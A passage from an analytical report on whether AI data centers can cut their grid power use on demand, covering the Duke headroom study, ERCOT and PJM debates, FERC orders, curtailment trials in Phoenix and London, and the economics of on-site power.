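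The result therefore depends on developers building those plants, and Aurora put no limit on construction despite the risk of equipment shortages. This makes the result a weak test of the Duke figure, which was calculated assuming no new plants. The winter shortage also lasts 15 hours, compared with curtailments averaging 2.1 hours in the Duke study. Aurora assigned no probabilities to these events, and in its slides it described the amount of early curtailment that ERCOT can rely on as "unclear".

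### Ten gigawatts beside ERCOT's forecasts

Rhodes and Weber calculate that peak demand would reach about 100 GW in 2030 if it kept growing as it did from 2020 to 2025. ERCOT's adjusted forecast for that year is 139 GW, and the utilities' unadjusted figures total about 208 GW. The Duke study's 10 GW would cover roughly a quarter of the gap between the trend and the adjusted forecast, and less than a tenth of the gap between the trend and the utilities' figures.

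On April 15, 2026, ERCOT projected that peak demand would reach 367.8 GW by 2032, about four times the record peak. Within two days, its chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said ERCOT expected less growth than the forecast showed, Energy Outlet reported. ERCOT also told the state commission that it had "concerns" about using the preliminary figures in reliability and transmission studies. Texas Scorecard explained that many projects may arrive late, be smaller than planned or never be built.

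The connection queue has the same problem. By May 21, 2026, it held about 438 GW of large loads, 89% of it from data centers, according to Butler. Rhodes and Weber estimate that powering all the large loads then in the queue would require moving all US power plant construction to Texas and roughly doubling its pace. Even so, the more mature projects could exceed the headroom estimated in the Duke study. Walton (2026) reported in *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection* that CenterPoint, a Texas utility, expected 14 GW of its requests to qualify for the Batch Zero study. Qualifying only gets a project into the study, though, and some of those developers will probably drop out when they have to commit money.

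### The PJM market monitor's objection

Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets, argued in November 2025 that data center flexibility cannot replace generating capacity under PJM's rules. PJM pays for capacity ahead of time through auctions, so that enough plants are available when demand peaks. If it buys less capacity because data centers have promised to cut their power use at those times, it has to be sure they will.

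PJM's market monitor did not think PJM could be sure that data centers would cut their use when needed. PJM's demand response programs call on customers mainly in emergencies, and the monitor considers them effectively voluntary because the penalties are weak. PJM also has no direct way to make a specific data center cut its use at a given moment, and data centers are designed to run almost without interruption.

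Energy Central's *Is data center flexibility a 'regulatory fiction'?* reports the monitor's estimate that capacity costs could rise from about $400 million to more than $5.4 billion if 10% of the new AI load failed to respond when needed. The jump is plausible because the auction pays the same price for all capacity, so when supply is tight, a small increase in the amount PJM has to buy can raise the price of all of it.

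The Duke formula does not account for data centers that fail to cut their demand when required. If a tenth of the 10 GW of flexible load in Texas kept running during the hour of record demand, total demand would exceed the ceiling by 1 GW. Spare power plants might cover the excess, but planners would then need to reserve some of that capacity for data centers that fail to respond.

On November 25, PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2025), filed a complaint with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission. It said that existing and forecast data center demand had by itself significantly increased the cost of PJM's capacity auction for 2026/2027. It objected to PJM connecting data centers "that it cannot serve reliably" (quoted in PA Environment Daily, *PJM Market Monitor Files Complaint With FERC*, 2025). The monitor asked FERC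 to rule that PJM may add large data centers only when it has enough transmission and generating capacity for them.

The monitor also wanted a separate capacity auction for data centers, open only to new generation. A PJM spokesman told Utility Dive that PJM was discussing the issues with its members and expected to send one or more proposals to FERC.

In *Dispatchability, Not Vibes* (2025), Arushi Sharma Frank of Luminary Strategies accepts most of this criticism, agreeing that PJM's existing demand response is no substitute for capacity. But she argues that the monitor overlooked loads that must follow dispatch instructions. She describes a CLR as a power plant in reverse, because it provides live data, is penalized for poor performance and has a known location on the grid. The data center can meet its dispatch targets by using batteries or generators or by shifting work, so its users need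 not notice a cut in grid power.

Location is the main practical difference between the two grids. ERCOT's design dispatches and prices each controllable load resource (CLR) at its own point on the network. PJM generally calls on demand response by wider zone, and many of its resources are bundles of small customers whose exact locations PJM does not know. Frank thinks PJM could adopt the Texas approach, though changing its market rules would take longer than developing the technology.

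Frank was promoting her own proposal, an ERCOT rule change that would let planners study CLRs as dispatchable so that the CLRs could connect earlier. The location-based dispatch she described was not yet running. She expected it within two years, while slides from Agentic Infra (2025), presented in support of the rule change, gave a date of the third quarter of 2026. ERCOT had approved the design, but in November 2025 there was no operating record to test the monitor's doubts.

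Frank and the monitor agree more than their exchange suggests. Frank had written earlier that no realistic market payment would persuade a large AI data center to curtail, because an interruption would cost it far more than the payment. She proposes rewarding flexibility with an earlier grid connection instead. That is probably a much stronger incentive, but the customer receives it at the start, so once the data center is running, ERCOT has to rely on its power to dispatch the load and on penalties for ignoring instructions.

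### Federal orders that leave Texas out

FERC had already begun to change the rules elsewhere. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to write clear terms for data centers that share a site with a power plant. In January 2026 it approved a process for Southwest Power Pool, which runs a grid in the central United States, designed to support connection decisions within 90 days. In June it let the same operator offer large customers non-firm service for up to seven years while network upgrades are under way, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). This resembles the temporary flexible service that Norris and colleagues had in mind.

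On June 18, 2026, FERC sent orders to all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction: PJM, Southwest Power Pool and the operators for California, New England, New York and the Midcontinent region. Each had 60 days to defend its rules for large loads or propose new ones. The orders cover connection studies, the allocation of transmission costs, data centers with their own generation, new services for flexible loads, and studies of power plants that serve large loads nearby. FERC also gave the operators 30 days to report how they would secure enough generation.

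In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested a threshold of 50 MW for a large load, lower than the 75 MW in Texas. According to the law firm Van Ness Feldman, FERC found that existing services may not suit customers willing to limit their electricity use. FERC told operators to consider services for loads that can curtail, including interim service during upgrades. The orders themselves did not change any tariff.

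The operators filed their proposals on November 16, about three months after the original deadline. PJM proposed studying new large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review, Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

None of the six orders applies to ERCOT. FERC's authority over wholesale markets and transmission rates rests on interstate trade, and ERCOT's grid lies almost entirely within Texas. Only a few direct-current links connect it to neighboring grids, so it is not synchronized with them. ERCOT still has to meet national reliability standards that FERC approves, but Texas largely decides on what terms a data center there connects and when it has to cut its power use.

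## Whether AI data centers can make the cuts

The Duke formula lets the new load fall to zero whenever the grid needs it to. How far a real data center can cut its load depends on the computing it does. Norris and colleagues assume that AI data centers are better suited to these cuts than older ones because more of their work can wait, and they give training as the main example.

Training builds an AI model by running large amounts of data through it, which can take weeks or months. A training run regularly saves its progress in files called checkpoints, so an operator can stop it when power is short and restart it later from the last checkpoint. Inference is the use of a finished model, for instance to answer a chatbot question. Chatbot users expect answers right away, so their requests can't be put off until after the evening peak, but some inference, such as sorting a large archive overnight,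 can be delayed.

Norris and colleagues cite a 2024 EPRI estimate that training accounts for 30% of a model's yearly energy use and inference for 60%. They warn that inference would take a larger share if companies developed fewer models. The current split is unclear, because wider use of AI raises inference's share while larger training runs lower it. At the 2024 shares, pausing every training run would cut power draw by about 30%, enough for the average cut in the Duke study but not the deepest ones. The possible cut also varies widely by site, because a campus that only trains models could in principle stop altogether, while one that serves users could hardly stop at all.

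*Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (2026) simulates one training site and two inference sites responding to the grid. The training site supplied 84% of the total energy cut, mainly because it was much bigger. It cut its own energy use by about 2.5%, compared with about 4% for the two inference sites. At the inference sites, real-time requests had to run at full speed, and the rest could slow only until their power reached 78% of normal. Inference sites can therefore supply many shallow cuts, but not deep ones.

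Data centers have rarely joined demand response programs, even though researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2012 that some could shed 10% of their load within 15 minutes. "Rethinking Load Growth" attributes the low participation to contracts that penalize downtime, buildings shared by many tenants, and payments too small to justify the effort. A faster grid connection would not remove the first two obstacles.

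### Four ways to draw less from the grid

| Method | How deep | How long | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay work | Up to the whole share of work that can wait | Hours, or longer if deadlines allow | Late results, and lost computing if no spare chips can catch up |
| Move work to another site | As much as the other site has room for | As long as that room lasts | Spare chips elsewhere and slightly slower answers |
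| Slow the chips | Roughly 18% to 55% | As long as users accept slower work | Less computing per hour |
| Switch to on-site power | Up to 100% | Often 2 to 4 hours for batteries; generators run as long as fuel and permits allow | Equipment, fuel and local pollution |

A data center can delay work with little loss only if it has idle chips later. A site that runs at full capacity all year, as the Duke study assumes, has no spare hours to catch up, so every delayed job pushes back another one and the computing is lost. A site that normally runs at 70% of capacity could catch up overnight.

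Moving work also requires idle chips in a place with enough power. Khanal and colleagues found that shifting work between zones of PJM reduced the cost of the power system by 6% in 2028 and 19% in 2038, because it avoided building plants where data centers cluster. Moving work within Texas could likewise relieve an overloaded line, but in a statewide shortage the work would have to leave Texas.

Operators can slow chips within seconds by capping their power, and the chips lose relatively little speed at first. Khanal and colleagues cite measurements that put this flexibility at 18% to 55% of average power use, depending on the task. Cooling takes 30% to 40% of a data center's energy, according to Norris and colleagues, and operators can also cool the building more at midday and less in the evening.

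On-site power is the only one of the four options that can cut any data center's grid draw to zero without stopping its work. Cost, fuel and air quality rules limit its use.

### The trials so far

The best-known test took place in Phoenix in May 2025. Emerald AI, a startup that makes software for controlling data centers' power use, worked on it with the chipmaker NVIDIA, Oracle, EPRI and the utility Salt River Project. The team used 256 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, in a commercial Oracle data center. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, and *Nature Energy* later published the results.

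Each job had a label for how much it could slow down over three to six hours: not at all, or by up to 10%, 25% or 50%. On two days when local demand peaked, the software had to cut power by 25% for three hours, with 15 minutes to ramp down. It did so by slowing chips, pausing jobs and giving some jobs fewer chips, and no job slowed by more than its label allowed. The team ran 33 experiments in all, including a reenactment of a 2020 emergency in California in which a 15% cut deepened to 25%.

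This is good evidence that a mixed cluster can deliver a 25% cut on request. But the team had profiled every job beforehand, and it measured the power of the GPUs, not of the whole building. The software also could not adjust real-time inference, which ran on 14 of the 32 machines in one of the four job mixes. Pausing everything else in that mix would have cut power by at most about 56%.

A London test in December 2025 was harder. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that National Grid and EPRI sent 22 sets of instructions over five days, some without warning, to a cluster of 96 newer GPUs drawing 130 kW. The software had no advance information about which jobs would start or finish. It cut power by 30% within 40 seconds, and in another test by 40% in about a minute. It also held cuts of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours. *Power-Flexible AI Factories*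 (Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, 2026) reports that the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their normal performance in an extended cut, so lower-priority jobs bore nearly all of the loss. The jobs were training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and batch inference, with no users waiting for answers.

Williams and colleagues also tested inference, using two identical 60 kW clusters in Ashburn, Virginia, and Chicago. They limited the power of the Ashburn GPUs for three hours while a load balancer sent requests to whichever cluster answered faster. About 10% of the traffic moved to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kW, about 5% of the cluster's size. Answers from Ashburn started about 30 milliseconds later on average, which few users would notice. The paper calls the requests "live inference traffic", but a benchmarking tool generated them. Both cities are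 on the PJM grid, so the shift could relieve Virginia's power lines but would do little in a shortage across PJM.

The cuts in these trials were deep enough for most of the curtailed hours in the Duke study. At the 0.5% limit, a 25% cut is enough in about 60% of those hours, or roughly 106 of 177 a year. The London cuts also lasted longer than the average event in either the Duke or the EPRI model. But the Duke study calls for cuts of more than half in about 22 hours a year, and none of these trials went past 40%. Johnson and colleagues call the Phoenix result "considerably shallower" than what they found necessary. In their model, most regions cut more than 90% in at least one hour.

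Better software will probably narrow this gap, but I doubt it can close the gap at sites that serve users. Khanal and colleagues use a workload mix from industry estimates in which 30% of the work must run immediately, 50% can wait or move, and 20% can stop. Even with perfect control, that mix allows a cut of 70% at most. Any deeper cut would require on-site power or shutting off users.

The other uncertainty is scale, since a 1 GW campus is about 7,700 times the size of the London cluster. The next step is for NVIDIA to use Emerald AI's software at Aurora, a 96 MW data center that Digital Realty is building in Virginia. In October 2025 the companies had not yet said how far Aurora would cut its power, according to Axios' *Nvidia backs new data center to reduce electricity spikes* (2025). In September 2026 they still expected to switch it on later that year. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* describes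 a test larger than London's that covered equipment other than GPUs. In it, the company Verrus used a 70 MW testbed at a national laboratory to show fast curtailment and disconnection from the grid.

### What the lost computing is worth

A 1 GW data center running at full load all year uses 8.76 million MWh. A curtailment rate of 0.5% would reduce that by 43,800 MWh.

AI companies do not publish what a megawatt-hour of computing earns them, but construction costs give a rough floor. In his testimony to Congress in March 2025, Norris (2025), in *Congressional Testimony of Tyler H. Norris of Duke University*, put Project Stargate, a data center program announced that January, at $500 billion for 15 to 25 GW. That is $20 billion to $33 billion per gigawatt. If the owner has to recover this over five years, which is an assumption about how fast chips age, the costs are:

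| For a 1 GW site | Value at construction cost |
| --- | --- |
| One MWh of computing | about $460 to $760 |
| A year's curtailment at 0.5% | $20 million to $33 million |
| A year of operation | $4 billion to $6.7 billion |

Connecting a year earlier is therefore worth about 200 times what a year's curtailment costs. The dollar figures are rough and nearly two years old, but the ratio depends only on the 0.5% curtailment rate, assuming a lost hour is worth about as much as any other.

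That proviso may not hold. Grids are tightest on hot afternoons and evenings, when many people are using AI services, and a deep cut could break contracts or drive customers away. Even so, over five years of curtailment, the lost hours would have to be worth about 40 times the average to cancel out the gain from starting a year earlier. At the 1.5% rate that may apply to recent years in Texas, the figure is about 13 times. A developer that delays buying its chips until it has power also loses less by waiting than this comparison suggests, because it has no chips sitting idle.

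Accepting curtailment in exchange for a faster connection looks very good for a developer that would otherwise wait years, as long as the curtailment stays near the promised rate. A connection with no cap on curtailment is riskier. In Britain, for example, a customer with a non-firm connection can lose all its power during faults or heavy loading, typically without compensation.

### Why owners may prefer on-site power

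On-site power looks expensive for so little use. If backup for a 1 GW site costs $100 million a year to own and supplies 43,800 MWh a year, it costs about $2,300 per MWh before fuel. That is at least three times the value of the computing it saves, measured by construction cost, so pausing training that can wait is cheaper than running it on backup power.

Data center owners have good reasons to use on-site power when they have to draw less from the grid. Their customers notice nothing, one system covers cuts of any depth, and nobody has to decide whose computing job to pause. Many data centers already have diesel generators for grid outages, and using them for curtailment costs little beyond fuel and maintenance, if regulators allow it.

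On-site power can defeat part of the purpose of flexibility, because the capacity that the grid avoids building may be built at the data center instead. Johnson and colleagues add that capacity at the data center costs more per unit and draws on the same short supply of equipment. Small turbines and diesel engines can emit more carbon dioxide than the grid plants they replace, and they release exhaust near where people live. Econdash's *Dark smoke rose above a Virginia data center* (2026) reports that diesel generators started up at a Digital Realty data center in Ashburn during a heat wave in July 2026, and dark smoke drifted over the site. Batteries avoid the smoke but run down during long curtailments.

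Some developers go further and supply most or all of their own power. Morstyn, Zhou and Whitfield call this "grid defection" and attribute it to the long waits for a connection. Varun Sivaram, in *Data centers can be good citizens* (2026), argues that it makes AI more expensive and raises costs for everyone else, because private plants compete with the grid for turbines and transformers. Sivaram is Emerald AI's founder and chief executive, so he has an obvious interest in data centers staying on the grid. But his point about turbines is sound, and it applies equally to a flexible data center that buys its own turbines.

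### How 25% came to unlock 100 GW

Norris presented the Duke results to a House energy subcommittee on March 5, 2025, a month after publication. Speaking for himself, not Duke, he said the existing system could take on "up to four or five Project Stargates", or more than $2 trillion of data centers, at a 0.5% curtailment rate. He repeated the warning that the country would still need new peaking plants and a larger grid, and in a footnote he called for follow-up studies without the simplifying assumptions. He also suggested that existing customers could supply some of the flexibility. He took Stargate's power demand from Sivaram's article "America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out to Power the AI Revolution", written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a policy institute.

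Norris told the subcommittee that reaching this potential "does not require new technologies". That is true if data centers use on-site generators, but nobody has yet shown that they can reach it with software alone.

Later accounts of the study dropped more of its conditions. In *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress*, a blog post about the Phoenix test, NVIDIA cites the Duke study for the claim that data centers could unlock 100 GW by cutting their use by 25% for two hours at a time, for less than 200 hours a year. Each number is close to an average in the study, but together they describe a data center that never has to cut by more than 25%. Under the study's method, the grid has no headroom for such a data center. If Texas added 10 GW of new load that cut its use by 25% in the hour of record demand, total demand would still be 7.5 GW above the ceiling.

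The retelling also makes the Phoenix result look like proof that data centers can deliver the full 100 GW, since the software achieved the 25% cut that NVIDIA says is enough. Colangelo and colleagues make the same claim in their paper on the test and add two errors. They describe 200 hours a year as "far less than 1% of the time", but it is 2.3% of the year. They also say the 100 GW would need no extensive new transmission, which the Duke team did not test.

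These details affect whether electricity will limit the growth of AI. Colangelo and colleagues say 100 GW would be enough for a decade of projected growth. That is about twice the 49 GW of new data center demand that EPRI projects between 2024 and 2030. If a 25% cut were enough, power would hardly constrain AI before the mid-2030s. If data centers must be able to cut their use almost to zero, the limit would instead be how quickly they can buy batteries and generators. Forecasters of AI progress do not appear to have used the study much, so the debate has mostly been among energy researchers and companies with a commercial interest in it.

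### The AI Energy Management Alliance

On September 16, 2026, Google, NVIDIA and Emerald AI launched the AI Energy Management Alliance to win faster grid connections for flexible data centers. Its members include the AI developer Anthropic, the utility National Grid and the power producers Constellation and NRG. Harder (2026) reports in *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers* that the alliance is technically a relaunch of a demand response group from 2014 that had become largely inactive.

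In his launch article, Sivaram repeats the 100 GW figure and says data centers would need to be "just moderately flexible" in the worst hours of the year, although those hours need the deepest cuts. He told reporters that data centers should get faster connections only if their cuts are "verifiable and enforceable", which would answer part of the PJM market monitor's objection.

Norris spoke for Google at the launch. He had joined the company in November 2025 while finishing his PhD, according to Duke Today's *Climate Pathfinder* (2025). He said Google had committed 1 GW of demand that it can reduce when needed, through agreements with utilities around the country. That is about 1% of the headroom the alliance advertises.

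The people and companies involved have close ties. A month before the Google job began, Axios described Norris as an adviser to Emerald AI. NVIDIA has invested in Emerald AI, and an Emerald AI slide deck lists Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, as an individual investor. The deck also lists as an adviser the president of Salt River Project, the utility that helped set the targets for the Phoenix test. These ties are a reason for caution about the trials, because Emerald AI sells the software and helped run the trials and write up the results. They don't change the Duke calculation, which anyone can repeat with public data.

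Parker (2026), in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, says the alliance will count cuts from batteries and generators paired with a data center, as well as cuts from software, and will judge sites by the service they deliver. The measures Parker lists are response speed, duration, predictability and behavior in an emergency, but they do not include the depth of the cuts.
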